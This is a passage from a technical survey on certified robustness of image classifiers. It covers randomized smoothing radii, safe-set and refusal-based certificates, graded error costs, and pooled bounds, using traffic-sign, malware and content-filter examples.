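The numerator is the score. In the denominator, Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ, and ∇g is the gradient of g, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input. The starred norm is the largest change along the tangent plane that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. For ℓ2 perturbations, it is the ordinary length of the gradient. For perturbations in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers, it is the largest absolute value of any gradient entry. If the score is 2, φ leaves the input unchanged and no gradient entry exceeds 0.01 in absolute value,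 the ℓ1 radius is at least 200.

The same reasoning gives no certificate for an input with a negative score, because a tangent plane limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise. A harmless program is therefore not guaranteed to keep the label "harmless".

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on Malimg, a set of malware files stored as 512 by 512 images with one pixel per byte. The task was to recognise one family, Allaple.A. Their network was right 97.9 per cent of the time on unaltered files, about as often as networks with randomized smoothing, and its ℓ1 radii were about a hundred times larger than theirs. Computing one certificate took 0.003 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for Gaussian smoothing, and the certificate has no statistical error. Because each pixel runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 radius of 200 means that the file would still be detected if an attacker rewrote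 any 200 bytes.

That is less useful than it sounds, as Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge, because malware authors can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes a great many bytes without changing what the program does. For other norms, the radii were only comparable with those of existing methods. On the harder task of telling cats from dogs, the convex network was 68.0 per cent accurate, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best competing network. Convexity restricts what a network can learn, at least with present training methods.

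A one-sided certificate is also easy to inflate. The developer can add a constant to the score so that more inputs count as sensitive. Increasing the constant increases every radius for the sensitive class. In the limit, the classifier labels everything as malware, with infinite radii and no correct answers on harmless files. Pfrommer and colleagues prevented this in their comparisons by choosing the constant so that both classes had equal accuracy on unaltered inputs.

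*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on the same technique. It certifies only the "unsafe content" verdict of a filter that screens combinations of an image and a text. For a harmful input, this verdict is the acceptable output, so it is the only member of the safe set. The filter judges many noisy copies of the image and text, and the smoothed filter returns "unsafe content" if the share of flagged copies exceeds 0.000046, compared with the one half that a majority vote would require.

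For an attack on the image alone, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.000046)), where p is the share of flagged copies and 0.000046 is the threshold. The second term is −3.91, which adds 3.91σ to every radius compared with a threshold of one half, where the term would be zero. At σ = 1, this addition is nearly as large as the average image radius of 3.99 that Delattre and colleagues report for hateful memes. When the attacker may also add one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, the average is 3.76. Both averages cover only the 100 of 400 examples for which at least one of the compared methods proved a guarantee.

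Delattre and colleagues call the low threshold conservative, because an attack succeeds only if it pushes the flagged share below 0.0046 per cent. The low threshold makes the filter less likely to miss harmful content but more likely to raise false alarms. With their 10,000 copies and 1 per cent error rate, four flagged copies are enough to prove that the share exceeds the threshold. A harmless meme that the underlying filter wrongly flags in one of every 2,500 copies would therefore get the same label as a hateful one. They report that smoothing makes the filter less accurate, mainly because of the noise in the text. A large radius for the sensitive class is useful only if the error rate for the other class is tolerable.

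### Refusal as a safe output

Developers can also create a middle ground by adding an output. If a classifier may decline to answer, even a two-label filter has a safe set that is neither invariance nor empty: {malware, refuse}. In general, the safe set becomes

S = { true label, refuse },

and the promise is that an attacker can cause a refusal but never a wrong answer. Researchers call this certified detection, since the classifier in effect detects every successful attack within the limit.

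Some definitions replace the true label with the classifier's prediction for the unaltered input. The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses this version. The two versions agree whenever the classifier labels the unaltered input correctly. If it misreads the unaltered 50 sign as 100, the prediction-based version puts 100 in the safe set, so an attack that preserves the error doesn't violate the guarantee.

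Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the true label in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. They defend against patches, such as a sticker on a sign. The attacker may change every pixel inside one small square, placed anywhere in the image. The promise has the same form, although the set of permitted inputs is not a ball. Their method, HiCert, covers parts of the image with 36 different masks, which overlap enough that any permitted patch lies completely under at least one.

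HiCert classifies the received image and 36 masked copies of it. It issues a warning, which serves as the refusal, if any copy gets a different label from the unmasked image or gets the same label with confidence below a set threshold. Before deployment, the developer can certify a clean image if every masked copy that the classifier misclassifies has confidence below that threshold.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image and obtains a wrong label. One mask hides the whole patch, so that masked copy is identical to the clean image under the same mask. If the copy gets the true label, its label differs from the patched image's, which triggers a warning. If it gets a wrong label, the classifier's confidence in that label must be low, because the clean image was certified. The copy then triggers a warning whether or not its label matches the patched image's.

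Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 50 sign for which the classifier misreads some masked copies as 100. Earlier methods that only compare labels cannot certify such a sign, because an attacker may find a patch that makes the classifier label the whole image and all its masked copies 100, leaving no disagreement to detect. HiCert can still detect the attack because the classifier has low confidence in its label for the copy whose mask hides the patch.

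On ImageNet, with patches covering 2 per cent of the picture and a confidence threshold of 0.8, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Labels only | HiCert |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified and certified | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| Correctly classified, certified and answered without a warning | 69.3% | 42.4% |
| Correctly classified images that trigger a warning | 16.0% | 48.6% |

The first two rows are shares of all images, and the last is a share of the correctly classified ones. HiCert is clearly better on the first row, the usual headline measure, and comes close to the network's ordinary accuracy of 82.5 per cent. But that measure also counts unattacked images that the system refuses. The older approach gives more correct answers with a guarantee, which may be more useful.

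HiCert issues more warnings than the older approach, but it lets through only 6.1 per cent of the images that the network misclassifies, compared with 37.9 per cent. Whether this is worth a warning on nearly half of the correctly classified images depends on how much disruption a warning causes. Human inspectors at a checkpoint might tolerate that many warnings, but they would probably be unworkable for a car that reads signs all day.

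At a threshold of 1, HiCert certifies every image and issues a warning on every image. The proof still holds, because a classifier that always refuses satisfies f(x′) ∈ {true label, refuse} for every x′ at any distance. Such a classifier is useless despite its perfect certificate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* makes the same point about its own definition, and therefore reports how many clean inputs the detector refuses.

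Its detector can run on any trained network, but the guarantee covers every successful attack within the declared radius only if the developer knows the network's Lipschitz constant. That constant limits how fast the scores can change, so an attacked image that has only just crossed into a wrong class cannot have a large lead for that class. The detector refuses every image whose lead is too small for the declared radius. On CIFAR-10, with a network whose constant was known, it caught every successful attack within that radius, but the share of clean images that it refused rose steeply:

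| Declared ℓ2 radius | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images refused | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 95.0% |

Any invariance certificate can produce a detector if the system answers only when it can certify the received image at the declared radius, and refuses otherwise. Any answer it gives is the one it would have given for the clean original, so the promise holds for every input, but a weaker certificate makes the system refuse more often. A detection rate of 100 per cent therefore can't be used to judge a detector's quality without the refusal rate on clean inputs.

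If refusal is in the safe set, the certificate does not limit how many refusals an attacker can cause, even when the classifier rarely refuses clean inputs. Refusal therefore belongs in the safe set only if the system has an acceptable way to carry on without a label. For a car that cannot read a speed-limit sign, keeping to the last known limit may be acceptable. But if the car brakes hard whenever it cannot read a sign, an attacker could cause a rear-end collision just by making the sign unreadable to the classifier.

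## How the radius depends on the most likely safe and unsafe classes

For a smoothed classifier, the safe-set radius depends on two class probabilities: p_s, that of the most likely safe label, and p_u, that of the most likely unsafe label. The formula is

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_s) − Φ⁻¹(p_u) ).

No perturbation shorter than R can move the label outside the safe set. The formula for R has the same form as the one for the invariance radius, but with the most likely unsafe label in place of the runner-up.

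### Deriving the radius from the shift bound

By the shift bound, a perturbation of size r changes each class's Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. The most likely safe class starts at Φ⁻¹(p_s) and the most likely unsafe class at Φ⁻¹(p_u), so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r/σ if the first falls and the second rises. The gap therefore stays positive while r is below R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_s) − Φ⁻¹(p_u)). The other unsafe classes start with probabilities no higher than p_u, so they cannot become more likely than the safe class at a smaller r. When r is below R, the same safe class is thus more likely than every unsafe class at every permitted input. This is the fixed-class condition, which guarantees a safe label.

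Cohen and colleagues derive the invariance radius by comparing the top class with one rival at a time, and no comparison depends on the probability of a third class. The safe-set proof is therefore the same, except that it omits the comparisons with safe rivals.

R is negative if the smoothed classifier already returns an unsafe label for the unaltered input, because p_u is then larger than p_s.

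### A sign that could be 50 or 30

Take a second photograph of a 50 sign, again with σ = 0.5, on which the votes divide more evenly:

| Label | 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability p | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Position Φ⁻¹(p) | −0.126 | −0.253 | −1.282 | −1.645 |
| Safe? | yes | yes | no | no |

For invariance, the rival is 30, and the radius is 0.25 × (−0.126 + 0.253), or about 0.032. For the safe set {50, 30}, the rival is 80, and the radius is 0.25 × (−0.126 + 1.282), or about 0.289, which is nine times as large. Within these radii, an attacker who changes only one colour value of one pixel could change it by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in the first case and up to 74 in the second.

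A perturbation of size 0.2 lies between the two radii. It can lower the probability of 50 to 0.30 at worst, and it can raise the probability of 80 to at most 0.19 and of 100 to at most 0.11, so the car's classifier cannot output either unsafe label. But it might raise the probability of 30 as high as 0.56, so the classifier may output 30 instead of 50.

The common shortcut of replacing the rival's probability with 1 − p_A certifies nothing here because the label 50 has less than half of the votes. The shortcut is especially conservative for a safe set, because 40 of the 55 percentage points it assigns to the rival belong to a label that the developer accepts.

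The shortcut's loss in practice depends on the noise. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the two-class formula helps most when σ is large, because the votes then spread over more classes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček found that the average invariance radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61 when he bounded the runner-up's probability separately. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, report only minor gains from a similar change, but they worked with σ between 0.25 and 0.5. They also explain that the shortcut once seemed reasonable because Cohen and colleagues, using 100 noisy copies, had mostly seen votes for one or two classes, whereas they more often saw votes for several when they used 1,000 copies.

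### When accepting another label increases the radius

If the predicted label is safe, it supplies the first term of both formulas, and the radii differ only through the rival. Writing p_B for the probability of the runner-up, the safe-set radius exceeds the invariance radius by

(σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) − Φ⁻¹(p_u) ).

If the runner-up is unsafe, it is also the most likely unsafe label, and the difference is zero. If the runner-up is safe, the difference is positive unless an unsafe label ties with it. On the photograph it is 0.257. Other choices of safe set give these radii:

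| Safe set | Most likely unsafe label | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| {50} | 30 | 0.032 |
| {50, 80} | 30 | 0.032 |
| {50, 30} | 80 | 0.289 |
| {50, 30, 100} | 80 | 0.289 |
| {50, 30, 80} | 100 | 0.380 |
| {30, 80} | 50 | none |

The radius is more sensitive to p_u than to p_s when p_u is small, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near zero. Lowering p_u from 0.10 to 0.01 would raise the radius for {50, 30} from 0.289 to 0.550. Lowering p_s by the same nine percentage points, from 0.45 to 0.36, would reduce it only to 0.231. A developer may therefore enlarge the safe-set radius more by eliminating occasional unsafe predictions on noisy images than by raising the probability of the correct label.

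For invariance, R is the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities. For a safe set with several labels, a larger radius can sometimes be proved. In the worst case that Cohen and colleagues construct, 50 occupies a half-space behind the image and 80 a half-space ahead of it. Just beyond 0.289, 80 overtakes 50. But the votes for 30 must lie in the region between them, and after the shift they make up at least 37 per cent of the total, compared with 24 per cent for 80, so the classifier returns 30, which is safe. A bound that pools the votes for 50 and 30 can therefore give a larger radius.

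### Pairwise and groupwise radii

Xin and colleagues define two radii for an input with true label y, and write Ω_y for its set of unsafe labels. If p_max is the highest class probability overall, the groupwise radius is

r_group = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_max) − Φ⁻¹( highest p_k among k in Ω_y ) ),

and the pairwise radius for one unsafe label j is

r_pair(j) = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_max) − Φ⁻¹(p_j) ).

The groupwise radius equals R whenever the predicted label is safe. The pairwise radius for an unsafe label j guarantees only that the classifier will not output j. On the photograph, the pairwise radius is 0.289 for label 80 and 0.380 for label 100. The smallest pairwise radius always equals the groupwise radius, because the most likely unsafe label is the first that could become as likely as the most likely safe label.

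Their ordering theorem applies if the most likely label is not in Ω_y. Then, for every unsafe label j,

r_pair(j) ≥ r_group ≥ r_invariance.

All three radii have the same first term. The second term uses the probability of label j alone for the pairwise radius, the highest probability among the unsafe labels for the groupwise radius, and the highest probability among all labels except the predicted one for the invariance radius. Each set of labels contains the one before it, so the highest probability cannot decrease from one radius to the next.

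Xin and colleagues note that the first two radii are equal when j is the only unsafe label. The last two are equal whenever the runner-up is unsafe, however many other labels are safe.

The condition is necessary because a classifier's prediction can be stable but dangerous. If the classifier labels a 50 sign as 100 with probability 0.9, the invariance radius is large, but the groupwise formula subtracts Φ⁻¹(0.9) from itself and gives zero. Xin and colleagues' rule that a wrong prediction has radius zero avoids this case. Without the rule, the ordering still holds for an input misclassified as another safe label.

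### Estimating the radius from noisy copies

When a developer estimates the class probabilities by sampling, the formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of p_s and an upper bound in place of p_u, but the radius shrinks. Xin and colleagues compute these as one-sided confidence bounds from vote counts. The procedure for a lower bound with error α gives a value above the true probability at most a fraction α of the time.

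Their algorithm for the groupwise radius has five steps. Here m is the number of unsafe labels.

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of the input and choose the label with the most votes, A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for every label.
3. Compute a lower bound on the probability of A with error α, and insert it into the shortcut formula. This is the standard estimate.
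4. Compute a lower bound on the probability of A with error α/2. For each unsafe label, compute an upper bound with error α/(2m), and keep the highest of these. Insert the two results into the formula for R. This is the safe-set estimate.
5. If the larger of the two estimates is positive, return it together with A. Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues normally used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Suppose that, with these settings, the second batch of votes for the photograph splits in exact proportion to the class probabilities. Step 4 then gives a lower bound of 0.4448 for class 50 and an upper bound of 0.1033 for class 80. The safe-set estimate is 0.281, slightly below the true 0.289. The standard estimate is negative, so the algorithm returns 0.281.

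The algorithm uses two batches because chance often inflates the winning label's vote count, so estimating the label's probability from the same votes would tend to overstate it. The fresh copies in the second batch avoid this bias because they are independent of the first vote.

With only 100 copies, class 30 gets more votes than class 50 in the first batch in over a quarter of runs. This mistake makes an invariance certificate fail, because class 30 is not really ahead of class 50. It has little effect on a safe-set certificate, for which the algorithm then tries to prove that class 30 stays ahead of classes 80 and 100. That holds up to a radius of 0.257.

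The published algorithm does not check that A is safe. If the classifier classifies the sign as 100 with probability 0.9, step 3 gives a radius of about 0.64 and step 5 returns it, even though the developer wanted to exclude that label. This is harmless in Xin and colleagues' own tests, which count a wrong prediction as radius zero, but anyone who drops that rule has to add the check.

A certificate also describes the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, while a working system predicts from a small sample. Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine abstains unless the top label is significantly ahead of the runner-up. To separate 50 from 30 on this photograph at the usual 0.1 per cent error rate, it would typically need about 3,700 copies. With 100 copies, it would almost always abstain, even though both labels are acceptable. A system that predicts this way must therefore either include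 abstention in its safe set or use many more copies.

### Dividing the error among the unsafe labels

Step 4 divides half of the permitted error among all the unsafe labels because nobody knows in advance which of them is the most likely. In their 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues require a similar division for invariance certificates. They divide α by the number of classes (1,000 on ImageNet) and criticise Voráček for dividing it only between the top class and the runner-up. To limit the loss from this division, they merge rarely chosen classes into a single group, which typically leaves three to five groups.

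For a single radius, however, the finer division is unnecessary if a separate batch has already fixed the top class. One unsafe label is the most likely, even if nobody knows which. The upper bound for that label falls below its true probability with probability at most α/2. The highest of all the upper bounds is at least as large, so the chance that it is too low is also at most α/2. Voráček argues similarly that bounding the rival with the most votes is enough, whether or not it is the true runner-up.

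The stricter rule is appropriate when the same votes also choose the top class, or when a proof relies on many bounds at once. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is an example of the second case, since its guarantee that a label stays among the k most likely uses bounds on all the class probabilities together.

The dispute makes little difference to the radius at the usual sample size. Dropping the division raises the estimate for the photograph by less than 0.001, and would raise it by only about 0.002 even with 998 unsafe labels.

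### Taking the larger of two estimates

More seriously, step 5 may raise the error rate above α. Xin and colleagues state that their estimates hold with confidence of at least 1 − α, and their appendix proves this for each estimate separately. But the algorithm returns the larger estimate, which the proof does not cover. An estimate that is too high is more likely to be the larger one, so the returned value can be wrong more than a fraction α of the time even if each estimate is not.

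Adding the two error rates gives a limit of 2α, but the errors overlap. For the same votes, the lower bound in step 4 is never higher than the one in step 3, because it allows less error. If it overshoots the true probability of A, so does the bound in step 3. The returned radius can therefore be too large only if one of two things happens:

- The lower bound in step 3 is too high, which has probability at most α.
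- The highest upper bound in step 4 is too low, which has probability at most α/2.

A union bound, which adds these probabilities, gives 1.5α. With α = 0.001, the proven error rate is 0.15 per cent instead of the stated 0.1 per cent.

The real error rate may well be lower. The standard estimate can easily exceed the true safe-set radius only if nearly all the votes that A did not get go to one unsafe label, and in that case the two estimates tend to be too high on the same samples. This argument is not a proof, but using the step 4 lower bound, with error α/2, in both estimates easily fixes the problem. The total error is then α/2 + α/2 = α, and at 100,000 copies the change barely affects the radius.

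Xin and colleagues measured how often the standard estimate was the larger one. For pictures of cats in CIFAR-10 and a network with ordinary noise training, the share grew with the number of unsafe labels:

| Unsafe labels | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate larger | 0.9% | 1.7% | 13.7% | 16.2% | 22.1% |

They summarise these results as less than 20 per cent, but the last figure does not quite fit. This pattern is expected. If few labels are unsafe, the runner-up is usually safe, so the shortcut greatly overstates the danger. If all nine other labels are unsafe, the safe-set radius equals the invariance radius, and the shortcut is nearly exact whenever two labels receive almost all the votes.

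The procedure Däubener and colleagues use for invariance certificates has the same problem. It bounds the top class and the runner-up separately, but returns to the shortcut if the two bounds sum to more than 1. Since the same votes decide which formula applies, the simple argument again gives 1.5α instead of α. They also choose the runner-up from the first batch and bound only that label, so a wrong choice adds a chance of error that they don't account for in their proof. Taking the highest upper bound among all the rivals avoids this second problem.

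Safe-set certification needs no extra runs of the base classifier, because the same votes can be used for every label. Xin and colleagues warn that the work can grow with the square of the number of labels if a developer wants to control every possible error. The number of pairs in the cost matrix does grow this fast. Their pairwise algorithm, as written, also draws new noisy copies for each unsafe label, but a developer can avoid this by reusing one set of votes.

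### Graded costs

A single safe set treats every unsafe label as equally bad. To take account of different costs, a developer can define one safe set for each cost limit t:

S_t = { k : C_yk ≤ t }.

The radius for S_t is the distance within which no attack can cause a cost above t. Raising t can only add labels to S_t, so the radius cannot shrink.

For the photograph, let 50 and 30 cost 0, 80 cost 1 and 100 cost 5:

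| Cost limit | Acceptable labels | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 30 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 50, 30, 80 | 0.380 |
| 5 | all four | unlimited |

An attack smaller than 0.289 cannot cause any cost, and one smaller than 0.380 cannot cause a cost above 1. For larger attacks, the certificate does not rule out the full cost of 5.

Only the ranking of the costs affects the radii. If the cost of reading the sign as 100 were 500 instead of 5, the first two rows would stay the same. This is useful because people can often agree that one error is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse.

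The method also means that a developer doesn't have to choose a single cutoff in a severity table. Gao and colleagues' severity levels for German signs put 30 at level 1. With those levels, no error above level 0 is possible on the photograph within a radius of 0.032, and no error above level 1 is possible within 0.289. A developer can publish both radii and let readers decide whether level 1 errors are acceptable.

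A misread sign can still receive a partial guarantee. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.50 for 80, 0.30 for 50, 0.15 for 30 and 0.05 for 100. The label 80 is unsafe under limit 0, so there is no certificate for that limit. It is safe under limit 1, where the radius is 0.411, so attacks smaller than this cannot change the prediction to 100, which would be a much worse misreading.

All these radii can be computed from one set of votes. Dividing the error among the unsafe labels ensures that all their upper bounds hold simultaneously with error at most α/2. With the repaired lower bound, the whole table has a total error of at most α.

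### Robust cost

The existing literature summarises graded costs differently. Zhang and Evans introduced a measure called robust cost, and Xin and colleagues adapted it to randomized smoothing. For an input with true label y and a perturbation limit ε, it adds up the cost of every error that the certificate fails to exclude:

Σ C_yj over all unsafe labels j with r_pair(j) ≤ ε.

The published figure is the average of these sums over all test inputs whose true label has at least one costly error.

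An attacker can obtain only one label per input, so the sum may be higher than any harm the attacker could actually do. On the photograph, the two ways of counting diverge once both unsafe labels are within reach:

| Perturbation limit ε | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost not excluded | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Robust cost | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Xin and colleagues use a limit of 0.5 in most of their experiments. The difference there is small, but with more labels it can reverse a comparison. Suppose an attacker can make one classifier give any of six wrong labels that cost 1 each, and can make another give a single wrong label that costs 5. The robust costs are 6 and 5, so the second classifier looks better, although an attack on it can do five times as much harm.

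Zhang and Evans justify the sum by saying that an input induces more cost if an attacker can turn it into more of the costly classes. This makes some sense if different attackers want different errors, since the sum then reflects how many of them could succeed. The sum also never understates the danger, because the highest cost cannot exceed it, so a low robust cost guarantees low harm. For matrices that contain only zeros and ones, Zhang and Evans instead measure the share of inputs for which at least one costly error remains possible, which counts each input once, as a safe-set certificate does.

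Xin and colleagues' rule for wrong predictions inflates the sum further. An unaltered 50 sign that the classifier misclassifies as 30 contributes 1 + 5 = 6 at any perturbation limit, even though classifying it as 30 carries no penalty and the true pairwise radii for 80 and 100 may be large.

Some of the published robust costs don't fit the definition. In one CIFAR-10 test, only one error carries a cost, so a network that certifies more inputs against that error must have a lower robust cost. Yet a network with ordinary noise training certifies 50.4 per cent of inputs with a robust cost of 0.18, while one trained with SmoothMix certifies 58.0 per cent with a robust cost of 0.39. At least one of the two measures must follow a different rule from the one stated, so they are not directly comparable in these results.

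## When several safe labels share the votes

The previous section gave a safe-set radius of 0.289 for a photograph of a 50 sign with class probabilities of 0.45 for 50, 0.40 for 30, 0.10 for 80 and 0.05 for 100. That radius comes from proving only that 50 stays ahead of 80. But to make the car read 80, an attacker also has to raise 80's probability above 30's. Treating the two safe labels together raises the provable radius to 0.383 for the same classifier. Changing the voting rule gives a radius of 0.518, but it produces a different classifier with its own weaknesses.

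### Bounding the safe labels together

The shift bound also holds for the total probability of a group of labels. Take a group T of safe labels, and write P_T for its total probability and |T| for the number of labels in it. After a perturbation of size r, the group keeps a total of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_T) − r/σ). The largest of several numbers is never smaller than their average, so at least one label in T has a probability of at least

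Φ( Φ⁻¹(P_T) − r/σ ) / |T|.

The proof doesn't show which label this is, and it may differ from one perturbation to the next. If the bound exceeds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_u) + r/σ), the highest probability any unsafe label can reach, then some safe label wins. This argument proves the pointwise condition directly.

In the photograph example, labels 50 and 30 have a combined vote share of 0.85. At r = 0.383, their combined share is still at least 0.607, so the stronger one has at least half of that, or 0.303. Label 80 can also reach 0.303 at this r, so the guarantee extends no further. The equation for r has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly by repeatedly halving an interval.

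Pooling can also make the bound worse, because it divides by the number of labels. With σ = 0.5, three ways of splitting the votes give these radii:

| Votes for 50, 30, 80, 100 | Label 50 alone | 50 and 30 together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.289 | 0.383 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.415 | 0.466 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.531 | 0.383 |

Pooling helps when the safe labels have similar shares. The developer can compute the radius for the most likely safe label, then for the top two, the top three and so on, and keep the largest result. No other groups need checking, because the most likely safe labels have the highest combined share for any given group size.

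When the probabilities come from sampling, the best method is to count the group's votes together and compute one lower bound on the total. With 100,000 noisy copies that split exactly as in the first row, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, this gives a radius of 0.374. Bounding each safe label separately and adding the bounds gives 0.369, and the gap grows with the number of safe labels. The developer should choose the group from a separate batch of copies or divide the permitted error among all the groups tried.

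### Top-k certificates and MultiGuard

The averaging step comes from work on classifiers that return several labels. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies that a chosen label stays among the k most likely. An attacker has to raise k rivals above that label to push it out. The weakest of any t rivals can have at most their average probability, so the proof bounds it by dividing their total probability by t. The safe-set bound also uses an average, but applies it to the safe labels, the strongest of which must have at least their average probability.

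*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) pools labels both inside and outside a given set. It is meant for pictures that show several objects. The base classifier names k′ labels for each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels named most often. The certificate guarantees that at least e labels from the set are among those k.

If k′, k and e are all 1, the smoothed classifier returns one label, and the certificate guarantees that this label belongs to the given set. With S as the given set, that is a safe-set certificate. Their Theorem 1 then requires that, for at least one number t of safe labels,

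Φ( Φ⁻¹(P_t) − r/σ ) / t > Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_u) + r/σ ),

where P_t is the total probability of the t most likely safe labels. On the photograph, t = 1 gives 0.289 and t = 2 gives 0.383. The theorem speaks of the picture's true labels, but the proof never uses the fact that they are true, so it holds for any safe set. Jia and colleagues point out that their result contains the older invariance and top-k certificates, which are the cases where the given set has one label. They don't mention the safe-set case.

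They also measured the effect of pooling on 500 pictures from VOC 2007, which has 20 kinds of object and an average of 2.5 per picture. The smoothed classifier returned three labels. At radius 0.5, the certificate guaranteed 66.4 per cent of the true labels with pooling and 48.8 per cent without it. This setting favours pooling because the base classifier could name only one object per noisy copy, so its votes were split among several correct answers. The gain is probably smaller when each picture has one true label and the other safe labels are merely tolerable.

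The top-k paper proves that its radius is tight, meaning that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger one. Jia and colleagues state no such theorem for MultiGuard. But for safe sets, the radius is also tight when the class probabilities are known exactly, which can be shown with a construction similar to those in the earlier proofs.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of size 0.383 to the photograph. The base classifier assigns 80 to the half-space furthest ahead in the attacker's direction, 100 to the strip behind it, and the safe labels, 50 and 30, to everything further back. If 50 lies behind 30, the attack leaves 50 with 0.186 of the votes and 30 with 0.420. If 30 lies behind 50, it leaves 50 with 0.453 and 30 with 0.154. The base classifier could use the first arrangement for 56 per cent of noisy copies and the second for the rest, depending on a feature of the noise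 that the perturbation doesn't affect. The original class probabilities would stay the same, but after the attack 50, 30 and 80 would each have 0.303 of the votes. For any larger perturbation, a suitable mixture puts 80 ahead of both safe labels, so nobody can prove a radius above 0.383 from these four probabilities. The same argument works for more safe labels by mixing more arrangements.

A top-k certificate guarantees something different from a safe-set certificate. Suppose a top-2 certificate guarantees that the true label, 50, stays among the two most likely labels. An attack could still leave 80 first with probability 0.46 and 50 second with 0.44, and a car that acts on the first label would speed up. Conversely, if the probabilities are 0.50 for 30, 0.28 for 80 and 0.20 for 50, the car gets a safe label even though the true label is third.

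The two radii can still be the same. On the photograph, the top-2 radius for label 50 is 0.289, which is also the safe-set radius without pooling, because both proofs compare 50 with 80. A top-k guarantee suits a search engine or a person looking through a list of suggestions. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the top-k paper certified that the correct label stayed first for 46.6 per cent of pictures at radius 0.5, and in the top five for 62.8 per cent. The second figure doesn't measure how harmful the other four labels are.

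### Voting by group

The developer can also change the voting rule. A group vote first compares the total votes for the safe set with the total for all other labels, and then returns the most likely label in the winning group. The safe set wins as long as its total stays above one half, so the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(P_S),

where P_S is the total probability of the safe set. This is the shortcut formula from the first section, but here it loses nothing, because the vote has only two candidates. For the photograph, 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.85) gives 0.518. The classifier still returns 50 when nobody attacks, and an attack within the radius can at most change that to 30.

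A plurality vote doesn't use the safe set, so a developer can certify one classifier against several safe sets and revise them later. To use a group vote, the developer has to define the groups before the sign is classified. In practice, this means a fixed division of the labels, such as {30, 50} and {80, 100}.

The group vote doesn't always give the larger radius either, because it pools the unsafe votes too. With votes of 0.80, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, it again gives 0.518, while the plurality vote gives 0.531. With more labels, the two rules can even return opposite answers (again with σ = 0.5):

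| Votes | Plurality vote | Group vote |
|---|---|---|
| Six safe labels at 0.10 each, one unsafe at 0.40 | unsafe | safe, radius 0.127 |
| One safe label at 0.45, eleven unsafe at 0.05 each | safe, radius 0.380 | unsafe |

In the first row, most noisy copies get an acceptable label, but the safe labels split the vote and lose to a single unsafe one. The group vote corrects this, although the label it returns has only a tenth of the votes, and the choice among the six safe labels is arbitrary. In the second row, the group vote rejects a safe label with 45 per cent of the votes and returns an unsafe one with 5 per cent. The eleven unsafe labels may just be scattered mistakes on noisy images, but together they have a majority. This risk is greater when the list of labels is long and the safe set is small, as on ImageNet.

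Lowering the threshold below one half lets the safe group win with a smaller share of the votes. At a threshold of 0.4, the safe label in the second row wins with a radius of 0.064. But as with Delattre and colleagues' content filter, the favoured group also wins more often when it shouldn't.

A developer can't run both rules and report the larger radius for each input, because each radius holds only for its own rule. The group vote seems the better choice when the groups are fixed in advance and the base classifier splits its votes mainly among labels in the same group. Otherwise the plurality vote with a pooled bound is safer, since it doesn't change the classifier and can increase the radius but never reduce it.

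### Hierarchical classifiers

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method related to the group vote, in which a root classifier chooses a group of labels and a separate leaf classifier chooses the label within it. An attacker who fools either classifier can change the final label, so the guarantee for that label is the smaller of the two classifiers' guarantees. If every label in the chosen group is safe, a safe-set certificate needs only the root's guarantee.

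The hierarchy for the 43 German traffic signs grouped the labels by the sign's shape. The root classifier identified the shape from LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, and was right 98 per cent of the time. The leaf classifiers used smoothing on camera images. At σ = 0.5, the hierarchy raised the average radius for circular signs only from 1.620 to 1.642, and their certified accuracy from 56.5 to 58.4 per cent. For triangular signs, certified accuracy rose from 50.7 to 58.9 per cent. Over all signs, though, certified accuracy was about the same as without the hierarchy.

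Grouping by shape does not prevent a 50 sign from being misread as 100, because all speed-limit signs are circular and fall in the same group. The root's robustness also depends on attackers not altering the LiDAR data. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked that data, they succeeded on 91 per cent of circular signs with depth changes of up to about 3 centimetres. They exclude such changes as too visible.

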